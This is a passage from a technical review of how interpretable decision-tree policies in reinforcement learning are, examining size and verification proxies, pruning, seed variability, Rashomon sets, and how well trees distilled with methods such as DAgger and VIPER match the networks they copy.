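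Such a test might well contradict the proxies in some cases, because operations that are slow for a person can be fast for a computer. A processor multiplies by 22.592 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person working by hand takes much longer to multiply. Size in bytes can even increase when readability improves, as it would if "velocity" replaced "s[1]", which represents the car's velocity in the unfolded code.

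### Verification time

Another proxy is the time a computer needs to prove something about a policy. In LunarLander, for example, an engineer may want to prove that the policy never pushes the craft downwards near the ground. A program called a solver searches for a state within the given limits where the policy would do so. If the solver shows that no such state exists, it has proved that the policy is safe in this respect. The proof covers only single actions, so it is not enough to establish how the policy behaves over time.

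According to Kohler and colleagues, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama argued in 2018 that trees are more interpretable than networks because computers verify them faster. Kohler and colleagues object that researchers verify the two with very different software, so the times partly reflect the quality of the tools. In their own experiment, they timed verification only for networks. They generated 500 random questions per environment about whether a certain kind of state exists, and kept the times for those where the solver proved that none does. Verification time fell steeply as the networks became more interpretable by the two proxies, size and running time, and they call this another validation. But larger networks use more bytes and take longer to run and verify, so the three measures would move together even if none were related to how easily people can read a network.

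In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) avoid the software problem by comparing how hard questions about a model are to answer in principle. For a given question, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class belongs to a lower complexity class. Their models have yes/no features and two possible outputs. Their results for trees also cover a slightly more general kind of diagram that tests each feature at most once on a path.

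| Question about one input | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are at most $k$ feature values enough to fix the output? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Are these particular values enough? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
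| With some values fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any of the other entries in the table, and that $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder than NP.

An algorithm can answer the first question by working through a tree from the leaves upwards. The braking car from earlier tests for an obstacle and then for a red light. If both are present, one change at the light test is enough to reach "drive on". At the obstacle test, the current branch leads only to "brake", so the algorithm takes the other branch and adds one more change. The answer is two, because the car would drive on only if the obstacle disappeared and the light stopped being red. The algorithm visits each node once, however many combinations of features there are.

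All four questions are harder to answer for networks than for trees, but the ranking of trees and linear models depends on the question. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the approach to the opposite question, how many features could change while the output stays the same, and again ranks trees and linear models above networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, under a standard kind of assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36.

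They don't claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive, and they note that their analysis concerns the worst case and that the results depend on the choice of questions. For readability, the more serious problem is that a complexity class describes a whole class of models, so a tree with four leaves and a tree with 40,000 fall into the same category. A short verification time does show that an engineer can use a program to get reliable answers about a policy, which is valuable whether or not anyone can read the policy.

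### Pruning a tree in view of the reader

Ringer and Tokic use the simplest of these proxies, the number of leaves. They start with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them in steps, so the reader can see the number fall. Their main method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), runs the policy and counts how often the agent passes through each node. It then removes a batch of the least visited nodes, runs the smaller tree and measures its return. If the return is too low, DACP rejects the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately.

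The lowest acceptable return at step $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big),$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return of the previous tree, $R_{\text{base}}$ that of the original tree, $\Delta$ the largest drop allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ a fixed floor. Suppose that the original tree scores 500, the allowed drop is 25 and the floor is 450. After a tree that scores 490, the next must reach 465. After one that scores 460, the next must reach 450, because the floor applies. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix combines the terms differently, so that the floor no longer holds.

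In CartPole, the last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six while maintaining performance. A figure shows the eight-leaf tree with the doomed branches in grey, and a reader can see exactly what will go. LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with continuous controls, went less smoothly. These are some of the steps that Ringer and Tokic report:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the original network's return |
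|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 116, and was back above 200, the score at which the task counts as solved. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes improves return by removing branches that had overfitted to accidents of the training data. Chance could also explain the improvement, because the values after the ± signs, presumably the spread between episodes, are large. If each average covered 100 episodes, the drop of 38 points from 32 leaves to 31 would be only about twice its standard error. Ringer and Tokic call the acceptance rule a non-inferiority test, but the formula compares averages without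 allowing for this uncertainty, so DACP may accept or reject an edit because of a lucky or unlucky batch of episodes.

The pruned trees are called "qualitatively transparent" because the sequence of edits is visible. This record is useful because an engineer can find the step at which return collapsed and see which branches had just been removed. But a reader can take in the edits only once the tree is small, since nobody could compare a tree of 1,024 leaves with its 887-leaf successor by eye. A six-leaf tree is also equally easy or hard to follow whether it was pruned from 1,024 leaves or trained at that size. The edit history helps explain how the tree came about, which is closer to algorithmic transparency than to simulatability.

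The return attached to each edit can also fail to show a change in behaviour. DACP starts with nodes that the agent rarely visits, which may include its responses to rare emergencies. Ringer and Tokic check the return because they recognise that some of these nodes are crucial, but the check works only if the emergency occurs during the test episodes. They ran no user study, and they accept that a larger tree with clear features could be more readable than a smaller one.

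### Scoring rules and programs

Some newer measures depend on the content of a policy's description as well as its length. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) records what a trained agent does and uses a program to search for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the record. In one task, two robots fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. A typical rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north.

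The main measure used by Veronese and colleagues, the activation rate, is how often the rules imply an action when the agent takes it. In the warehouse, the rate for the full set of rules rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The final rules therefore didn't account for most of what the robots did, although they look sensible and Veronese and colleagues describe them as readable and apparently meaningful. The rate was much higher for picking up a shelf than for moving around, probably because there are many ways to cross a warehouse but only one way to load.

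The activation rate does not count false alarms. A rule that always told the robot to load would score 100% for loading, because it would hold every time the robot loaded. The search penalises rules for recommending actions the agent did not take, but the rate alone does not show how often a rule does so.

Two further measures compare sets of rules. Syntactic distance is the share of rule conditions that two sets do not have in common, and semantic distance is the equivalent for the actions they recommend in the same states. During training, the semantic distance between the two robots' rules fell for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance stayed about the same. Feature coverage counts how often the rules mention each feature, but does not show whether a mention is necessary. Izza and colleagues showed that tests on a path through a tree can be superfluous. Veronese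 and colleagues offer a partial check by altering the values in the rules, for instance from "carrying a wanted shelf" to "carrying an unwanted one". The activation rate fell most when they altered what the robot was carrying or where the wanted shelves were. They leave evaluation with users to future work.

Bashir and colleagues come closer to measuring comprehension by using a language model as the reader. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and a third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The second copy makes five attempts, and the score measures how closely the best attempt matches the original program's behaviour. Kohler and colleagues object that this method is too slow for large experiments.

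Bashir and colleagues first tried the score on ten short programming problems, each with a clear solution and a deliberately unreadable one from a contest for obscure code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the clear programs and none of the obscure ones. A size measure would have got at least one of these pairs wrong, because the obscure program for listing subsets has four lines and the clear one has 13.

They then took 20 computer-generated policies for a strategy game and added lines of code that had no effect.

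| Generated policies | Same actions | Same match results |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 useless lines added | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| 23 useless lines added | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| A different program from the same set, chosen at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The score fell as the programs became more cluttered, and ten policies written by people showed the same pattern. When a program had 23 useless lines, GPT-4's reconstruction was no closer to the original than a randomly chosen program, so a score of 73% on actions indicates no understanding. In this second experiment, counting lines would have ranked the programs in the same order as the score.

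Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from a policy, and may fail on an unfamiliar programming language that its users know well. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. The score also depends on the model, since a better one might rebuild the cluttered programs too, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to read.

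Even a perfect score may not mean the reader has recovered the rule. In one example, the original program gave worker training priority over everything else, but the reconstruction did not. The two programs behaved identically because, early in the game, the player could not yet afford or carry out any of the competing actions. They might behave differently on a map where the player started with more resources and buildings.

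## Whether the tree in the figure is typical of what was learned

When a policy is trained, the starting states, the actions the agent tries and the initial weights of a network all depend on random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several seeds and report the average return with some measure of its spread. They rarely report how much the structure of the trees varies between runs. A figure usually shows a single tree, and readers have to assume that the other runs produced similar trees.

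Vos and Verwer trained each type of policy with three seeds on each of 17 tasks and report the mean return and its standard error. They display one tree for CartPole and one for CartPoleSwingup. Where they discuss these trees, they do not say which runs produced them or why they chose them. Selection also took place within each run, because DTPO keeps the best of the rounded trees it tests, about 150 in the main comparison.

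DTPO's three CartPole runs all scored close to the maximum of 500, so the return hardly depends on which run the figure shows. The choice would matter more for VIPER, an older method that copies a network into a tree. VIPER's trees averaged 367 on CartPole, with a standard error of 121. Two trees that scored almost 500 and one that scored about 125 would give roughly those figures. In that case, a reader who saw only one of the good trees would not know that another run had failed.

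Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, give more information about how the trees they display compare with the others. Their method, SYMPOL, also trains trees directly, and they report the average tree size as well as returns averaged over five training runs with five episodes each. They describe a tree displayed for a version of MountainCar as "comparatively small" and one for CartPole as "comparatively large". The CartPole tree has 59 nodes, about 50% more than the average of 39.4. Readers cannot tell from these averages whether the other trees tested the same features in the same order.

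Kohler and colleagues used the four-cell grid world to study Topin and colleagues' approach, in which performing a test is an extra action with its own reward. For each of 100 values of that reward, they trained every algorithm with 100 seeds and counted how many of the resulting trees had each shape. The best tree for all these values has one test. Yet when the reward was 0.5, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, almost always produced a tree with no tests, which takes the same action everywhere. In a further experiment with many different training settings, Q-learning found the optimal tree in only 3% of runs, so a figure showing only that tree would have made the method look successful.

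### Two optimal trees for the same grid

According to Kohler and colleagues, the grid has only two optimal trees with a single test, the one on x and the one on y described earlier. Their size and return are the same, but their actions differ in two of the four cells:

| Cell | Tree that tests x | Tree that tests y |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | right | down |
| Top right | down | down |
| Bottom left | right | right |
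| Bottom right (goal) | down | right |

The disagreement in the goal cell has no effect, because every action there has the same result. Either the agent's row or its column is enough to solve the task, but someone who saw only the tree that tests x, the agent's column, might conclude that the column is necessary.

The choice of tree would also matter if the grid changed. With an obstacle in the top-right cell, an agent that starts in the top-left cell and follows the test on x would push against the obstacle forever, while one that follows the test on y would still reach the goal. If the obstacle were in the bottom-left cell instead, the results would be reversed.

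### Why a small change in the data can change the tree

Most tree-learning programs work from the top down. They try every possible first test, keep the one that best separates the actions in the data, and then do the same within each branch. If two tests are almost equally good, a few records can determine which one is kept. Every later test depends on that choice, because the chosen test determines which data each branch receives.

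Some invented numbers show how this could happen in the grid. A tree copies a teacher that chooses at random between right and down in the top-left cell. The record, excluding the goal, contains 40 moves right from the bottom-left cell, 40 moves down from the top-right cell, and 21 moves from the top-left cell (11 right and 10 down). A tree that tests x gets the 10 moves down from the top-left cell wrong, while a tree that tests y gets the 11 moves right from that cell wrong, so the program chooses x. If two of those 11 moves, about 2% of the record, are missing, a tree that tests y gets only nine moves wrong and the program chooses y.

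In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) reports that in his own experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a tree "quite different from the original" with almost the same test error. He called this instability. It occurs when many different models have about the same error, so a slight change in the data or the method causes a jump from one to another.

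Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the agent collects its own data. A different test early in training can lead the agent to different states, which influence later tests. Marton and colleagues note that changing a test near the top of a tree can completely change the paths that states follow. They therefore collect more experience and use larger batches as training proceeds. Without the growing batches, SYMPOL's average performance on five control tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best result. These changes steady a single run, but they don't guarantee that two runs will produce the same tree.

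An arbitrary programming choice can affect which tree appears. All four actions are equally good in the grid's goal cell, so a program needs a rule for breaking the tie. Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher 100 times under each of two rules, and it consistently learned an optimal policy. When ties went to the action listed first, however, the teacher usually moved left in the goal cell. Its policy then used three actions, which a tree with one test cannot reproduce because it has only two leaves. Copying this teacher produced an optimal tree less often than copying one that broke ties at random. One of the suboptimal trees moves right if x ≤ 1 and left otherwise, so an agent in the top row moves back and forth between the two cells forever, and the average return falls to 49.75.

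### Rashomon sets

Breiman named the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type that perform almost as well as the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for trees that classify data. They score a tree $t$ by

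$$\text{Obj}(t) = \ell(t) + \lambda H_t,$$

where $\ell(t)$ is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, $H_t$ is its number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. Lower scores are better. If $t^*$ is the best tree, the Rashomon set contains every tree with

$$\text{Obj}(t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t^*).$$

Their program, TreeFARMS, finds the whole set without building every possible tree. For each partly built tree, it calculates a score that no completed version can fall below. If that score is above the limit, the program discards the partial tree and all its completed versions. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a leaf penalty of 0.005 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15 gave a set of about $10^{12}$ trees. Many of them are probably near-duplicates, since two trees can give the same answers with their tests in a different order. A figure could still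 show only a tiny fraction of the trees that do almost equally well.

Cynthia Rudin, who worked on TreeFARMS, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that if many models are good, some of them are likely to be simple, so researchers can often have a readable model without losing accuracy. This is a good reason to look for small trees, but the more good trees there are, the less a reader can learn about the task from any one of them.

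Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the data and suggests that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise. The grid world has no noise, yet it has two optimal one-test trees because two routes to the goal are equally short. Many sequential tasks have several equally good solutions, so their Rashomon sets may be large even when nothing in the task is random.

### Policies that behave alike until the task changes

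*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which policies must learn from the same data and behave identically in every state they can reach, but differ internally. The two grid-world trees would not qualify, because they act differently in the top-left cell.

Their experiment used a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks, each with a different seed, to copy it. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each state is, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

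Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten state features by how strongly small changes to them affected each network's output. The rankings differed. For example, fuel came second for some networks and the taxi's horizontal position for others. The published rankings differ only mildly, since the same five features fill the top five places for all 21 networks listed. But to save space, the list includes only networks that share their exact ranking with at least one other, so the rest may vary more.

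For five of the policies, they also calculated the probability of completing a longer task:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

No amount of testing on the five-job task could have distinguished these policies. The experiment does not show that the different rankings caused the different results, though, because it had no comparison group of networks with identical rankings. Those networks might have diverged just as much, since the training examples presumably did not cover a taxi's sixth job. The policies were also networks, so the experiment does not show how often trees that behave identically on the five-job task would diverge on a longer one.

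### What a single tree can support

Claims about a particular tree do not depend on whether it is typical. If an engineer installs the four-leaf CartPole tree, its four paths determine what the cart does, even if every other seed produced a different tree. If someone retrains the policy, the new tree may have different tests, and the engineer will have to read that one too.

A single tree can also prove that something is possible. Vos and Verwer needed only one successful tree to show that four leaves are enough for CartPole, so it was reasonable to highlight the best of six seeds. Showing that DTPO usually finds such a tree, or that a good policy must use the features in the figure, would require evidence from more than one tree.

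People easily slip from one kind of claim to the other. In the late 1970s, Breiman showed Colorado judges a large tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One of its tests was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge treated the test as evidence of who was to blame. A slightly different sample of cases might have produced a tree with no test for District N.

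Checking which features recur across seeds can support a claim about a task. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposes a measure of this kind for copied trees, giving the probability that the learning program will choose each feature for a particular test and then the distribution of thresholds for the chosen feature. With enough examples from the network, the program settles on a single best test, which removes the instability caused by a limited sample. However, a network trained with another seed could still lead to a different tree.

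Xin and colleagues also calculate the lowest and highest importance of a feature across the whole Rashomon set. Every good tree relies on the feature if its lowest importance is high, and none does if its highest importance is low. For the grid, one of the two optimal one-test trees ignores x and the other ignores y, so the lowest importance of each feature among these trees is zero.

For CartPole, there is modest evidence that the same structure recurs. Vos and Verwer show one tree, and Marton and colleagues show another, trained by a different method. Both trees test the pole's angular velocity first and rely mainly on that and the pole's angle. In the larger tree, tests on the cart's position appear mostly near the bottom. Two trees are too few to establish that this structure is typical, especially when nobody has said how they were chosen.

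Researchers can also measure how often trees agree. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes measures such as the share of examples that two trees classify the same way, and uses distances between trees to find the most stable one in a collection. For policies, a low rate of agreement is informative only alongside the consequences of the disagreements. The two grid-world trees agree in half of the cells, but an agent spends most of a long episode in the goal cell, where the trees always disagree and the disagreement makes no difference.

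Finally, researchers could decide before training which tree they will show, such as the one from the run with the median return, and put the others in an appendix. Training many runs need not take long. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL takes about 29 seconds to train on CartPole for a million steps, so 100 seeds would take less than an hour once the training settings are fixed. The two optimal trees in the grid world would still tie on return, so readers would need to see both.

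## Whether a readable copy matches the network it imitates

A tree copied from a network describes that network only where the two choose the same actions. How often they agree depends partly on the tree's training examples, each of which pairs a state with the action the network (the teacher) would take there. A standard tree-growing program then fits the tree (the student) to these examples. Copying methods differ in which policy they run to collect states and in how much weight they give each state.

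### How a tree learns from a network

In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the student learns from recorded episodes of the teacher's play. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain its main weakness in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a student errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states its teacher visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average when it plays an episode of $T$ steps itself. A mistake at any of the $T$ steps may take the student to a state the teacher never visited. The recordings have no examples from there, so up to $T$ further mistakes can follow. With 200 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the average would be 0.2 mistakes per episode if no mistake led to others, but it can reach 40.

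Ross and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle, because no example showed how to get away. Recording more of the teacher's play did not help, since the teacher never got stuck.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), also trains the student on states it reaches itself. The teacher plays the first round, and the program trains a student on the recording. In each later round, the student plays, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in every state the student reached. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) compares this to asking the teacher whether it agrees with the student's action and, if not, what the student should have done. The program adds these examples to the earlier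 ones and trains a new student on all of them. After the last round, it keeps the best student from any round. In a racing game with a human driver as the teacher, students trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off the track however many laps they learned from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student never fell off. These students were linear controllers, not trees, but a tree can also reach states that its teacher never visited.

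DAgger treats all disagreements as equally serious. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also uses the teacher's estimates of what each action is worth. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the return expected from following the teacher straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

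$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst available action. Suppose that the pole in CartPole is nearly upright, and that the teacher expects 100 more points after a move left and 99 after a move right. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the two figures are 100 and 20, the weight is 80. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so a state of the second kind is 80 times as likely to appear. A tree with few leaves will then tend to get the second state right at the expense of the first.

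| Method | Policy that visits the states | Source of the actions | Weight of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | teacher | teacher | equal |
| DAgger | teacher in the first round, then mainly the student | teacher | equal |
| VIPER | teacher in the first round, then the student | teacher | cost of the worst action |

VIPER's weighting produces much smaller trees than DAgger. Bastani and colleagues tested both on a version of the Atari game Pong that describes the screen with a few numbers. To reach the perfect score of 21, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes and DAgger's needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

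VIPER keeps its decision tree small by giving up accuracy in states where the choice of action matters little. This is sensible if the tree will be used to choose actions. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the network does in ordinary situations, because VIPER gives those states the least weight when it fits the tree.

### Agreement depends on which states count

The obvious way to check a copy is to measure its agreement with the network, which is the share of states in which both choose the same action. If $\pi$ is the network, $\hat\pi$ the tree and $d$ the distribution from which the states come, agreement is

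$$A_d = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big].$$

The value of $A_d$ for the same two policies can vary widely with the choice of $d$. In the four-cell grid, for example, the teacher described earlier moves left in the goal cell. Suppose it also moves right from both cells in the left column and down from the top-right cell. The table compares this teacher with two possible one-test copies over a 100-step episode starting in the top-left cell.

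| Tree | Reward collected | Agreement in the teacher's states | Agreement in the tree's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | 98 | 2% | 2% |
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left | 0 | 99% | 50% |

The second tree never reaches the goal, yet it has 99% agreement with the teacher in the states the teacher visits. The teacher spends 98 of its 100 steps in the goal cell, where the tree also chooses the pointless action "left". When the tree plays, it spends half its time in the top-right cell, where it chooses the wrong action, and agreement falls to 50%. This is still far higher than the figure for the optimal tree.

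VIPER would avoid this problem if the Q-values were exact, because the goal cell would then have a weight of zero. But in the experiments of Kohler and colleagues, this kind of teacher caused problems for VIPER too, perhaps because the learned Q-values for the four actions in the goal cell were not exactly equal.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap between agreement and return can be almost as large as possible. In one version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 199 cells. Moving down in the second cell from the left leads to a reward of 300, and the right-hand end has a reward of 299.5. The teacher goes left and then down to get the 300. A policy that always moves left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but gets no reward because it never moves down. A policy that always moves right gets 299.5, although it agrees with the teacher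 in only one of the 100 states it visits.

Which states to use depends on what the tree is for. If the network stays in control and the tree is meant to explain it, the states the network visits matter. If the tree will take over, the states the tree visits matter, which is why DAgger collects them. Extra examples from the tree's mistakes can make a small tree a worse description of the network, because some of its limited number of tests then cover situations the network never reaches. Neither set of states is enough to show what the network would do in new conditions.

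A high figure can also sound better than it is when an episode has many steps. Suppose that a tree and a network agree in 98% of states and that disagreements occur independently. The probability that they agree throughout an episode of 200 steps is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018,$$

so only about 1.8% of episodes would contain no disagreement, and the average episode would contain four. For 90% of episodes to be free of disagreement, the two would have to agree in about 99.95% of states.

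Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster, for example where the network has a curved boundary between two actions and the tree can only approximate it with steps. If all the disagreements fell in one episode out of ten, the other nine would match completely and the average would still be 98%. Readers therefore can't tell from the average alone whether the copy is slightly wrong in most episodes or badly wrong in a few. It would help to report the share of episodes without any disagreement and the states in which disagreements occur.

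### Why return cannot stand in for agreement

Researchers more often compare the returns of the teacher and the student. Bastani and colleagues show exactly how this comparison relates to individual actions. In an episode of fixed length,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and the states $s_t$ are those that the student visits. Each term is the cost of the student's action if the teacher took over on the next step. The term is zero when the two agree. It is also zero when they disagree and the actions are equally good, and it is negative when the student's action is better. Two policies with the same return may therefore agree everywhere, or may disagree often in ways that cost nothing or cancel out.

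Ringer and Tokic report returns for ten networks and the trees copied from them, with up to 1,024 leaves per tree. As they describe the method, the teacher generates a large collection of states and actions and the tree learns from those. These are seven of the pairs:

| Task | Network (teacher) | Tree (student) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
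| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

In LunarLander, the copy scored 84 points more than its teacher. Identical actions would have produced the same return apart from chance, so the two must have acted differently at times. By the formula above, the tree must have chosen better actions than the network in at least some states, but the number of such states can't be determined from these figures. One different decision shortly before each landing might be enough to explain the gap, or the two might have flown quite differently from the start.

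Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree performs better than the network but describes it less accurately. The task counts as solved at 200 points, and the tree reached this score while the network did not. An engineer trying to find out why the network landed badly could read the whole tree without finding the fault, because the copying had removed it.

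For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated robots that have to run or walk, the trees' returns were 56% and 46% of their teachers'. Ringer and Tokic attribute the shortfall mainly to the limit on leaves. Results from Bastani and colleagues give this view some support. Their much larger HalfCheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, scored 4,014 against its network's 4,189. That network performed less well, though, and may have been easier to copy. The actions in these tasks are also forces that vary continuously, so a tree and a network will hardly ever choose exactly the same one. Measuring agreement here requires a distance between actions, or a threshold for treating two actions as the same.

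Equal returns are no more conclusive. The Swimmer pair scored 355 with the same spread, which could mean that the copy is nearly perfect or that it swims differently at the same speed. Bastani and colleagues found a clear case of a difference that scores did not reveal in a simple version of Pong, where a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Their network and a 31-node tree copied from it both averaged the maximum of 250 points over 50 episodes. They then used a solver to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The network did not have this fault.

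Bastani and colleagues repaired the fault in the copy, a decision tree, by adding a test at the top that chose a safer action in the problem region. The solver then confirmed that the tree never loses, but this proof applied only to the tree. They could not say whether the network had other losing positions of its own, so the proof would give no guarantee to someone who deployed the network.

### Copies that match only on familiar data

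The Pong tree failed in a situation that had not come up in ordinary play. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure systematically in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They took small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and simplified one part of each instead of replacing the whole network with a tree. They then compared the original and simplified versions on data that differed from the training data in known ways.

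In the main experiment, the model learned to complete strings of brackets such as "([]){}". The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back in the string. It does this with attention, which compares a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier position and draws most information from the best matches.

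Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most, a method researchers often use to plot such vectors. They then ran the model with the reduced vectors and counted how often its prediction stayed the same. The test strings came in several groups of 20,000. Some had the same patterns of opening and closing brackets as the training strings but different types of bracket, some had new patterns, and some had deeper nesting.

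With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. A researcher who studied the four-dimensional picture would have wrongly concluded that the original model could not handle new patterns. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only in harder cases.

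Another simplification made the model look better than it was. The original spreads its attention over several positions, while Friedman and colleagues' simplified version attends only to the single best match. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeply nested strings. The LunarLander tree also did better than the network it was supposed to describe.

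The team repeated the experiment with larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java functions, and the tests included JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions matched the original more often on Java than on the other languages. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component lowered the match rate for repeated names to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages, counting only cases that the original got right. There was no visible gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data does not always reveal a difference.

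These experiments give reason to be cautious about copied trees, but they did not test any. The models were small, their task was to predict text, and the simplifications changed one component at a time. Still, a copied tree also depends on the states used to fit it, and it resembles the network's internal workings even less than these simplifications do. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting a simplification to a wider range of data might close some of the gaps, much as DAgger adds states the student visits to those the teacher visits. They doubt that it would close all of them, because a network may represent a feature only weakly and still need it in unusual cases. For a policy, the practical test is to change the environment, for example with heavier poles or new starting positions, and measure agreement between the tree and the network again.

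### Letting the tree act

The strongest reply to these objections is to use the tree instead of the network. If the tree chooses the actions, its match to the network no longer matters. Marton and colleagues make this argument for SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly, so the policy in the figure is the one that training optimised. A copied tree also becomes the acting policy once an engineer deploys it. The Pong tree's fault is then an ordinary fault in that policy, and the solver's proof applies to the system that plays.

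Replacing the network with the tree solves the problem of agreement completely, provided all the evidence concerns the tree. A return measured on the network, or a safety test that the network passed, is not definite evidence about the tree. The tree may also perform worse. An engineer who replaced the HalfCheetah network with its 1,024-leaf copy would lose 44% of the return, and the copy would still be far too large to read.

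Copying may also be the wrong way to find a good small tree. Topin and colleagues point out that copied trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. In the grid, no one-test tree approximates the teacher well. Training a tree directly on reward avoids this problem in principle.

Topin and colleagues treat each test as an action. The policy starts every decision in the grid with only the information that x and y lie between 0 and 2. It can test whether x ≤ 1, which narrows the range of x, or it can move, which resets both ranges to 0 to 2. The policy must not receive the actual coordinates, because it could then choose moves without testing and would not correspond to a decision tree.

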